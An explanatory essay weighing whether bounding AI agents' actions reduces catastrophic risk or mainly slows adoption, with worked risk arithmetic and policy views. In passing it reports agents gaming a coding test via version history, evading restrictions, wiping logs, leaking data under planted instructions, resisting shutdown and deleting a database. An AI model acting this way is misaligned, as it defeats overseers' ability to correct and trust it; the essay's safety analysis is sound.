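# Does limiting AI agents to bounded, reversible actions reduce catastrophic risk, or mainly slow adoption?

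## What bounded, observable and reversible mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools, so it can run code, change files, send messages and spend money as well as produce text. Most current agents combine a large language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition and takes the tool call, a single request by an agent to use a tool, as its unit of analysis. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, instead describes a system as more "agentic" the better it can adapt and reach complex goals in complex surroundings with little direct supervision.

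An AI agent's mistake can do harm straight away, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until a person acts on it. Companies and governments have responded by restricting what agents may do, but people in the field disagree about how far the restrictions should go and whether they help prevent the worst outcomes.

### From an instruction to a changed database

Suppose a company with 40,000 customers on file asks an agent to clean up its customer database by merging duplicates, correcting malformed addresses and removing dead accounts. The surrounding software typically sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as ones for database queries, email and files. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a query for every customer with no purchase since 2022. The software runs the query, adds the result to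 the model's context (the text it works from) and calls the model again for the next step. This loop may run sixty times before the agent reports that it has finished.

The agent's first calls only read data. Then one call merges 1,100 pairs of records, another deletes 3,000 accounts as dead because they show no purchase since 2022, and a third emails 500 people to ask whether their address is right. That night a billing program reads the new table and sends no invoice to anyone missing from it. If the deleted accounts included customers on prepaid five-year contracts, the company has lost some of its best accounts even though every tool call succeeded as requested.

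The three properties below concern an agent's changes to the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose users change their minds midway, separates these changes, which software can undo only in part, from the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point.

### Three separate properties

An action is bounded when something outside the model limits what it can affect, such as a permission, a spending cap or an isolated environment. An instruction to leave the billing tables alone does not count, because the model may misread it or an attacker may plant text that overrides it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also distinguishes training and prompts, which shape what an agent tends to do, from the environment, which determines what it can do.

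A bound limits the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with its access before someone or something stops it. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, and the blast radius is the second part. For the database agent, it depends almost entirely on the login. With the same model and prompt, the agent might reach only the customer table through one login, but every table and quite possibly the backups through an administrator's login.

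An agent's actions are observable if they are recorded and people can see them early enough to step in. Someone who opens a log on Monday can learn why the agent deleted something on Friday night, but it is too late to stop the deletion. Shavit and colleagues recommend keeping a ledger of the agent's actions as a lighter method than approving each one. They sensibly conclude that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve beforehand.

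Speed and log tampering can both prevent people from observing what an agent does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It also describes a software-patching agent that a malicious insider asks to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies therefore advise keeping agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs.

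Reversible is harder to define. In classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions in a formal model of the world, an action *a* taken in state *s* is reversible if some sequence of actions π then leads back to *s*, so that π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' tool calls, starts with this definition, then follows later work in treating reversibility as a matter of degree.

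The formula leaves out who is able to carry out π, and who has seen the changed state in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, which sorts agents' actions into five classes, supply both. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The party whose authority is in question can already write that state back without another person's help.
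3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may make an agent's actions observable without making them bounded or reversible. We also can't tell from an agent's permission to call a tool whether a mistake made with that tool can be undone.

Their second requirement, that actions be reversible, is stricter than the plain meaning of the word. An action is reversible if someone with the means and authority can restore the earlier state, so a deletion that only the database administrator can repair still qualifies, provided the administrator gets to it before the backup expires. But restoring Friday's backup on Monday wipes out every order that staff entered over the weekend, so Waghmare and Sufi insist that any test of an undo should check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work survives.

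When nobody can restore the earlier state, it may still be possible to compensate for an action by making up for its effect, as a refund does. The company in the example can apologize to the 500 customers, but they will still have read the first email. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notice, and counts deleted account archives and completed financial settlements as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* traces the idea of compensation to database theory and a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, in which a long transaction runs as a series of steps, each with a second step that offsets it if something later fails.

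The three properties come apart. Each action in this table has exactly one of them.

| What the database agent does | Bounded | Observable | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes dead accounts through a tool that reaches only one region's 900 records, with no log and no copy | Yes | No | No |
| Emails the whole customer list from an account with no sending limit, in slow batches that a manager watches on a screen with a stop button | No | Yes | No |
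| Reformats phone numbers in every table overnight under an administrator's login, unlogged, while the storage system keeps a snapshot that the administrator can restore before anyone uses the new data | No | No | Yes |

Strengthening one of these properties can weaken another. Anthropic ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. This isolation also kept out the monitoring software that corporate security teams rely on. Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

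The order of actions also matters, so judging each tool call by itself misses some risks. Reading the customer table leaves nothing to undo. But once the records are in the agent's context, any later call that sends text outside the company can disclose them, and restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure.

### Four kinds of constraint

An approval prompt asks a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could read freely but needed the user's permission to write files, run commands or use the network. In the database example, a manager would see the proposed deletion of 3,000 rows, with its condition about purchases since 2022, and allow or refuse it. This safeguard works only if the manager remembers the prepaid contracts. Shavit and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty, since the person needs enough context to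 understand what the approval will lead to, and has less time for each decision as the number of requests grows.

An automated check replaces the manager with a second model or a fixed rule, which allows or blocks the action without asking anyone. A rule that refuses any deletion of more than 100 rows, for example, is predictable but also blocks large deletions that the company wants. A model can apply a vaguer test, such as whether the deletion fits what the user asked for, but will sometimes get it wrong. Claude Code's auto mode is a check of this kind, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a secondary agent that compares new tasks with policy before they run.

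Boundaries limit what an agent can do without anyone having to judge each call. The most common form is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. It follows an old rule of computer security called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. If the password for the payment system never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, an attacker or some odd plan of the model's own. Boundaries can also be fairly fine-grained. Claude Cowork offers folders that the agent can only read, folders that it can change, and folders that it can change but not delete from. A database login with that last set of permissions would have let the agent merge records and correct addresses, but not delete the 3,000 accounts. Shavit and colleagues add two cruder limits: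 a complete ban on some actions, such as controlling weapons, and a timer that halts the agent until a person reauthorises it.

Undo works after the action, through snapshots, version histories, rollback commands or compensating steps. It doesn't interrupt anyone while the agent is working, but someone has to notice the error while the earlier copy still exists, so undo depends on observation more than the other constraints do.

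The four constraints affect different parts of risk in Anthropic's two-part account. Approval prompts and automated checks lower the chance that a harmful call runs. Boundaries limit the damage if it does, and undo reduces the lasting damage. Evidence that one constraint works or fails is therefore a poor guide to the others.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Losing 3,000 customer accounts is a bad week for a company. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. California put numbers on the idea in Senate Bill 53, a law on the developers of the largest AI models, enacted on 29 September 2025. In the copy of the text held in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to harm past one of two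 thresholds:

- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
- property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood shortly before passage, gives the same thresholds and three kinds of incident.

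The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not apply to agents built on smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

Agents could contribute to harm on this scale in three main ways. In an accident, the agent does damage that nobody wanted. In misuse, a person directs the agent to do harm or hijacks it with hidden instructions. In a loss of control, the agent acts in ways its developer or user can no longer correct or stop. The bill's findings mention both malicious use and malfunction, with loss of control among the examples, but its definition doesn't cover accidents well. If a closely supervised agent erased a hospital group's records by mistake and 60 people died as a result, the incident would pass the casualty threshold but match none of the three kinds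 of incident the definition lists. The definition is therefore more useful for its figures, which indicate scale, than for its list, which leaves out some of what could go wrong.

### The two claims and the facts that would settle them

The argument for limiting AI agents to bounded, observable and reversible actions is that it keeps each failure small, which lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to justify the drawbacks. The joint guidance from the cyber agencies leans this way. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the agencies tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature.

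The argument against heavy constraints is that they mainly delay useful work and drive people to systems with fewer safeguards, while doing little to prevent catastrophe. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues more narrowly that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. When a constraint causes work to move to a less controlled system, the shift is called displacement. A small example is an employee who tires of approval prompts and uploads the customer list to a personal AI account.

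The two claims are not exact opposites. Constraint could prevent a great many ruined databases, slow adoption noticeably and leave the risk of catastrophe about where it was. How much of each is true turns on questions of fact:

- How often does a person faced with an approval prompt stop a harmful action, and do automated checks do better?
- What do sandboxes and narrow permissions block in practice, and how do they fail?
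- How many of the actions that matter can someone undo, and how quickly must the mistake come to light?
- What does constraint cost in speed, finished work and adoption?
- Does displacement happen on a scale that cancels the gain in safety?
- Do limits that contain everyday accidents also reach misuse and loss of control? Shavit and colleagues were doubtful when they proposed many of these limits: they called their practices insufficient to fully mitigate the risks of the AI systems of their day, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

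## The case for bounding what agents can do

People who want bounds on agents worry less about how often agents fail than about how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that companies have also given agents more access, which raises the damage any one failure could do. A year before it described its containment methods, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It now grants such access routinely, and its developers get more done as a result.

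Training alone would be enough only if it made failures very rare, because small error rates compound over a long task, as Shavit and colleagues note. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish sixty steps without an error only about 55% of the time, if errors are independent. At 99.9% per step, about one run in seventeen still contains a mistake. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For example, Claude has looked through a project's version history to find the answers to a coding test. Supporters of bounds therefore want limits outside the model that cap the damage whatever the model does.

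### What a cap on losses is worth

Take a company whose agents occasionally fail, and count the cost of each failure in units of $10,000. Every failure costs at least one unit, and the costs follow a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth and insurers for very large claims because a few cases dwarf the rest. The chance that a loss X exceeds x is then

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means more very large losses. The exponents used here are illustrative and do not come from incident data.

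For any α above 1, the mean loss is α/(α − 1). With α = 1.1 that gives 11 units, or $110,000, although half of all failures cost less than $19,000. Now suppose something outside the model caps every loss at 100 units, or $1 million. The company might, for instance, keep no more than that in the account from which the agent pays. The mean loss under the cap is the area beneath the curve P(X > x) between 0 and 100:

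E[min(X, 100)] = 1 + (1 − 100^(−0.1)) / 0.1 ≈ 4.7

The leading 1 is the minimum damage from any failure, and the fraction is the area from 1 to 100. The cap reduces the damage in only 100^(−1.1), or about 0.6%, of failures, yet it cuts the mean loss by 57%. Without the cap, those failures account for 63% of the expected damage. To get the same reduction from training alone, a developer would have to prevent 57% of failures at every size.

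With α = 3, the same cap barely lowers the mean loss, from 1.5 units to 1.49995, because only one failure in a million would have cost more than $1 million. The case for a cap therefore depends on a heavy tail, and a company may not see the need for one from its own history. Even with α = 1.1, a company has a 53% chance of getting through a hundred failures without one large enough for the cap to matter, and its managers might then reasonably conclude that the cap was wasted effort.

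An exponent of 1.1 is close to the extreme. It implies that a tenth of the mean comes from losses above $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. But capping losses at that level lowers the mean only from 11 to 10, so the comparison still holds.

Real caps sometimes fail. Suppose this one fails in 5% of cases regardless of severity, perhaps because an administrator leaves an old password in place. The mean loss becomes 0.95 × 4.7 + 0.05 × 11, or about 5.0, so nearly all of the benefit remains. But if the cap fails in exactly the 0.6% of cases where the loss would have exceeded it, the mean returns to 11, even though an engineer who tested the cap on ordinary failures would never have seen it break. More generally, if the cap fails in a share q of these severe cases, the mean is about 4.7 + 6.3q.

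A boundary should therefore be judged by whether it fails in the cases that would do the most damage, not by its average reliability. Failures from careless configuration are probably closer to the random 5%, but an attacker who picks the most valuable target, or an agent able to work around its restrictions, would push q towards 1. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that hard-coded restrictions may lose their effect as agents improve, since an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade a person to take an action the rules deny to the agent. They suggested forcing all contact with the outside world through monitored channels, but doubted that the sandboxes of the time could contain highly capable agents. The arithmetic doesn't show how well boundaries have worked in practice.

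### Noticing in time

Being able to undo an action also limits losses, but only if someone catches the mistake in time. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund.

The chance of reversing a mistake depends heavily on how long it takes to notice. Suppose a company keeps backups for W days and takes an average of m days to notice a mistake. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, the chance of noticing before the backup expires is 1 − e^(−W/m). With a seven-day backup, the company catches 97% of mistakes in time if the average delay is two days, but only 39% if it is two weeks. Keeping backups for thirty days would raise the 39% to 88%, though restoring an older copy also erases more of the legitimate work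 done since.

The worst failures may also take the longest to notice. Staff notice a crashed service within minutes, but after a data theft everything appears to be in order. Anthropic warns that when planted instructions cause an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. It therefore leans towards inspecting what tools return before the model reads it, despite the added delay. If theft and unnoticed corruption of data cause most of the damage, undo will tend to fail in the severe cases, and that pattern destroys the value of a cap.

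Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who halts an agent after it has sent two of the invitations for a five-person meeting. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they start, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. They also want agents to be unable to interfere when a user tries to shut them down, which matters more for preventing loss of control than for handling scheduling errors.

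### Paying to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published an argument for caution that doesn't depend on heavy tails. Arrow and Fisher considered land that a planner could either preserve or develop, where development was irreversible and its benefits uncertain. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more later should count the lost chance to choose again against developing now, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Henry showed that a decision-maker who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

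In the earlier customer database example, suppose the company can save $10,000 by deleting 3,000 apparently dead accounts, but there is a 20% chance that they include prepaid contracts, in which case the deletion loses $40,000 of business. Deletion gains $2,000 on average, so an agent that compares averages will delete the accounts. Suppose also that waiting a month would reveal whether the contracts exist, but would reduce the savings by $1,000. The company would then delete only in the 80% of cases where the accounts are worthless, gaining $9,000 each time, for an average gain of $7,200, which is $5,200 more than it would gain by deleting immediately.

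Waiting is worthwhile only if it costs no more than $7,500 and the month could reveal something useful. If the month reveals nothing, the company has lost some savings. The same reasoning supports starting agents with narrow permissions, because a company can usually widen them next month but may never recover data that an agent discloses this month. It gives no reason to keep permissions narrow after the evidence is in.

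Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads much of the research on non-agentic AI, and his co-authors make a stronger demand in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They invoke the precautionary principle, under which developers should avoid experiments when the harm could be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%. Unlike Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the precautionary principle sets no limit on how much benefit is worth giving up by waiting, so it can justify a much longer delay.

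### From narrower permissions to no agents at all

Supporters of bounds disagree about how much freedom agents should keep. Anthropic is near the permissive end. It argues that the benefits lost by not deploying agents have grown large enough to weigh heavily in favour of adoption, provided that developers can make the products safe. Even so, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released in April 2026. It expects to release models of similar ability more broadly as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards improve.

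The clearest official support is the 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which puts containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. This is a form of the option-value argument that organisations should contain agents now and reconsider when they know more. The agencies accept the use of agents but ask organisations to limit what a mistake or an intruder could reach, as they would with any other powerful software.

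Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Existing rules often go by the computing power used to train a model, which he considers a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning as they run. The computing power agents use while running is hard to measure. He also finds it impractical to measure an agent's impact on its surroundings. Tracking which states of the world remain reachable after an action, for example, requires someone to observe those states, which is feasible in the small grid worlds where researchers test such measures but not on the open internet. An agent's own actions are easier to record. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once evidence shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk.

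That step-by-step reasoning has a weakness, because a risk that grows only slightly with each action can become large after a thousand. Counting actions also treats sixty database queries the same as sixty bank transfers. Osogami's limit would be more convincing if combined with permissions that distinguish queries from transfers.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, oppose only the most autonomous systems. Their scale of autonomy runs from programs in which the model has no influence over what happens next, through models that choose tools and decide when to continue, to systems that write and run new code. They favour semi-autonomous agents with reliable overrides and clear boundaries. They argue that developers can control which existing functions an agent calls, but can't foresee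 every breach by an agent that writes its own functions.

To reach this position, Mitchell and colleagues sorted claims about agents from research, product material, surveys and news by the values at stake, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow with autonomy. Their method can support that conclusion, but it cannot show how much the risks grow, because they did not measure how often harm occurs. Their definition of full autonomy is also hard to apply to programming agents. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of their autonomy scale. Inside a sandbox, however, it does not fit their verbal definition of a fully autonomous system, one that runs code "beyond predefined constraints".

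They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked other warning systems and found the error. The episode is good evidence for keeping a human decision between a computer's warning and a nuclear response, but weaker evidence for where on a five-level scale a software agent becomes too dangerous.

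Bounded AI limits a system's abilities. Developers would build a system that excels in one well-understood field and is too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, then keep its effects within that field small and easy to interrupt. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, fits this description. This approach has an advantage over permissions alone because a system that lacks the skills to break out of a boundary is less likely to defeat it in severe cases. But in some fields, the useful abilities can't be separated from the dangerous ones. A drug-design system may need no knowledge of politics or persuasion, but a system that automates AI safety research would need to understand how an AI could evade control. Supporters therefore exclude high-stakes fields that people still understand poorly, which rules out some of the most valuable uses.

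Tool AI is an older and simpler idea. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. The agent then takes that action, whereas the tool displays it with the reasoning and the alternatives, and lets a person decide. Google Maps, for example, recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky argued that even a very advanced AI could work this way, and would be extraordinarily useful but far safer than an agent.

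One objection was that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. Programmers could then remove particular human review steps once experience showed that the proposals were sound, which resembles widening an agent's permissions as evidence arrives. Others told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought this called for security measures to stop people launching unsafe ones. He underestimated how attractive ordinary agents would be to cautious companies as well. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the economic pressure against tools and also points out that people can misuse even a safe one. A person who follows a tool's instructions for an attack can do great harm even if the tool itself takes no action.

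Bengio and colleagues go furthest, proposing a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If companies build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes various harms and blocking the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. Bengio and colleagues also list milder measures, including narrowing an AI's knowledge, reducing the scope of its actions and shortening the period over which it can plan. They don't expect a sandbox to remove all of a system's influence, because the system can still affect the people who operate it.

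LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for the proposal in July 2026 and summarised it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The training rewards the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens in the world after it answers, so it has no incentive to shape events through its predictions. The mathematics suggests that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. LawZero acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes or larger agentic systems that contain the predictor. Its researchers are now working on such systems.

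### If bounded agents spread faster

Bounds could reduce the harm from each failure but leave total harm unchanged, because companies use safer agents more widely. Anthropic describes this wider use with approval, saying that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. It also says that tight limits on an agent let companies relax their oversight. More agents would then run with less supervision, and the number of failures could rise.

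In the worked example, the cap cuts the mean loss from 11 to 4.7, so the company could have about 2.3 times as many failures before its total expected loss returned to the old level. That is not a large margin. If the company used its agents 50% more, and weaker supervision made each task fail 50% more often, failures would rise 2.25 times and use up nearly all of it. The margin shrinks further if the cap is unreliable, as the table shows. "Severe" here means a loss that would exceed $1 million without the cap.

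| Tail exponent and cap | Mean loss, in units of $10,000 | Growth in failures that restores the old total loss | Growth in failures that restores the old number of losses above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, cap always holds | 4.7 | 2.3 times | No growth would |
| 1.1, cap fails at random in 5% of cases | 5.0 | 2.2 times | 20 times |
| 1.1, cap fails in half of severe cases | 7.8 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
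| 1.1, cap fails in every severe case | 11 | None needed | None needed |
| 3, cap always holds | 1.5 | Almost none needed | No growth would |

The last column matters more to someone worried about catastrophe. If the cap doesn't hold in a random 5% of cases, total expected loss returns to its old level once there are 2.2 times as many failures, but losses above $1 million don't become as common as before until there are 20 times as many. Most people who fear catastrophe would accept many smaller failures in place of a few ruinous ones, and the company would also get more finished work from the wider use.

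But the objection is much stronger if caps tend to fail when the stakes are highest. At q = 0.5, severe losses return to their old number if failures double, which could easily happen at a company that relaxed its supervision because it trusted the cap. The calculation also treats each failure as separate, so it omits harm that many agents cause together while each stays within its own limit.

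## The case that heavy constraint delays good uses and backfires

Critics of heavy constraint argue that useful work waits while companies and regulators hesitate, that checking uses up the time agents save, that people bypass controls that annoy them, and that developers or countries with fewer controls pull ahead. Each claim could be true without the others. Delay and checking only reduce the benefits of using agents, but bypassed controls and a lead for less constrained developers or countries could leave the world with more risk than before.

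### Benefits lost while deployment waits

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known version of the general argument in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that governments prevent the best outcomes when they plan around worst cases. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear.

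Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Suppose an agent that schedules hospital shifts would save nurses 2,000 hours a month. A six-month delay would lose them 12,000 hours that no later decision could recover. Arrow and Fisher, in their argument for keeping options open, also assumed that a planner learns something by waiting. With agents, much of the useful information comes from using them, so a hospital that waits six months to use one may learn little in that time.

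A constraint is also worth no more than the losses it prevents. If an agent brings in $100,000 a month and its accidents cost an average of $20,000 a month, a constraint that prevented every accident would pay for itself only if it reduced the benefit by less than a fifth. Supporters of bounds can fairly reply that the company probably doesn't know its average accident cost if rare failures account for most of it. They can also point out that a hospital could learn from a small trial on one ward, which is itself a bounded deployment.

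The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the main bottleneck to benefiting from AI across the economy, ahead of any shortage of models or tools. It calls for a "try-first" culture, with settings where companies could test AI under agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* uses drug approval as its example. If AI greatly increases the number of promising drugs, small improvements to the existing approval process may not be enough to keep up. It proposes regulating differently rather than less.

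The plan only partly supports the case against constraint, because it attributes slow adoption to complex regulation but also to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk management. Removing safeguards would not persuade a hospital that avoids agents because it distrusts them, and a well-publicised accident would deepen that distrust. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations, but this measures government activity and doesn't show whether hospitals or banks adopted AI any faster.

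### Checks that take longer than the work

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made the economic case against keeping people in the loop. He was writing mainly about AI systems that only advise, but the argument also covers agents that must ask permission for every action. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process can't reduce the total time below what the other steps take. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast.

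The database agent from earlier makes about sixty tool calls. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes for them and a manager spends thirty seconds approving each one. The job then takes forty minutes, thirty of them spent on approvals. With a new model that does its part in one minute, the job still takes thirty-one. Removing the approvals would make the job four times as fast with the old model but thirty-one times as fast with the new one, so the new model creates much more pressure to drop the approval rule.

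Branwen also argues that human overseers add less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. He sees a similar pattern in the American drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots and, he suggests, operational pressure was turning the people in charge into rubber stamps.

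His other argument is that agents will be more capable than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well. It can also choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself.

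Branwen's argument is a good reason to doubt that pure tools will stay competitive, but a weaker one against bounded agents. Much of the agency he describes happens during training or computation. A program can pick its own training examples or play a million games against itself without touching customer accounts. Developers could allow all of this and still limit what the finished agent may delete or buy.

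Branwen's trading example is Knight Capital, an American firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with orders. No firm in that business could feasibly have a person approve each order. But an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have added almost no delay and could have stopped the losses early. His strong argument against approval prompts therefore hardly applies to spending caps.

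Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. People who want far tighter control of AI agree with him about this pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online companion to their book, gives the same reasons as Branwen for why AI companies build agents: their users want them, and it makes business sense. A later section covers measurements of how much time and output are lost to constraints in practice.

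### When displacement raises total risk

An employee who pastes the customer list into a personal AI account bypasses the company's permissions, its logs and probably its backups. If enough people do this to get around a constraint, the constraint can make the company less safe, even if it works perfectly on every task done under it.

Let r₀ be the expected harm from a typical piece of work today, r_c the harm from the same work under the constraint, and r_u the harm if someone does it in an uncontrolled system. If a share d of the work moves to uncontrolled systems, the average risk becomes

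(1 − d) × r_c + d × r_u

Setting this below r₀ and solving for d shows that the constraint lowers total risk only while

d < (r₀ − r_c) / (r_u − r_c)

With r₀ = 10, r_c = 2 and r_u = 30, the limit is 8/28, or about 29%. If 10% of the work moves, the average risk falls from 10 to 4.8, so the constraint still removes about half of it. At 40% the average rises to 13.2, and the company would have been better off without the constraint. The limit is very sensitive to the three risks:

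| Risk today | Risk under constraint | Risk in uncontrolled systems | Share of work that can move before constraint backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 29% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 9% |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 80% |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | No limit |

Even a perfect constraint, with r_c = 0, backfires once a third of the work moves to uncontrolled systems. The worst design is one that annoys people without protecting them much, as in the third row, because it backfires after only a little work moves. If the uncontrolled systems are no more dangerous than what the company does today, moving work to them can't cancel the gain.

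A heavy constraint can also leave more risk than a light one, even when both are safer than no constraint. Suppose a light constraint cuts risk to 4 and drives away 5% of the work, while a heavy one cuts it to 2 but drives away 15%. The average risk is 5.3 under the light constraint and 6.2 under the heavy one. Managers should probably worry most about this version of the argument, because it applies even when far less than 29% of the work is driven away.

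All of these numbers are invented. Nobody appears to have measured the three risks on a common scale for the same work. Tests of particular safeguards give some idea of how far r_c falls below r₀, and surveys of unapproved AI use offer some evidence about d, although employees may use personal accounts for reasons unrelated to constraint. We know least about r_u. The formula also assumes that the work that moves is as risky as average. People may be most tempted to move the tasks that a constraint blocks, and if those are riskier than average, the true limit is lower. Some people will instead give up on the task or do it by hand, which loses the benefit but doesn't add to the risk from uncontrolled agents.

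Gartner (2026), a technology consultancy, makes the displacement argument without opposing constraint. In May 2026 it forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. The announcement includes no method for the 40% figure and no measurement of displaced work.

Gartner's diagnosis is more useful than its number. It thinks companies treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted, and then apply the same controls to all of them. Too much restriction of simple agents "slows delivery and drives shadow development", by which it means building things outside the approved systems. Too little restriction of autonomous agents leads to the incidents in the forecast. It recommends four levels of control:

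1. Agents that only read data need light controls, such as limited access and usage logs.
2. Agents that draft or recommend also need tests of accuracy, because people may trust a bad recommendation.
3. Agents that act after approval need a person to approve every action, and that review has to remain meaningful under time pressure.
4. Agents that act alone need enforced limits, continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and automatic halts.

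On this view, the problem is uniform constraint, and the most autonomous agents need tighter constraints than companies now apply. The forecast also implies that lax control reduces adoption, since a company that withdraws its agents after an accident loses their benefits. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, a news report on the forecast, ran alongside headlines that also suggest this. One was about an agent that wiped the database of a startup, PocketOS, in nine seconds. Another was about three-quarters of companies pausing or halting customer-service agents, though poor performance may be a bigger reason for that than accidents.

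### Losing ground to less careful rivals

A company can discipline an employee who uses a personal account, but it has no such power over a competitor, and a government has little over another country. The Trump administration's AI action plan described the United States as in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made both the innovation argument and the racing argument in the title of its response, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes with concern that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

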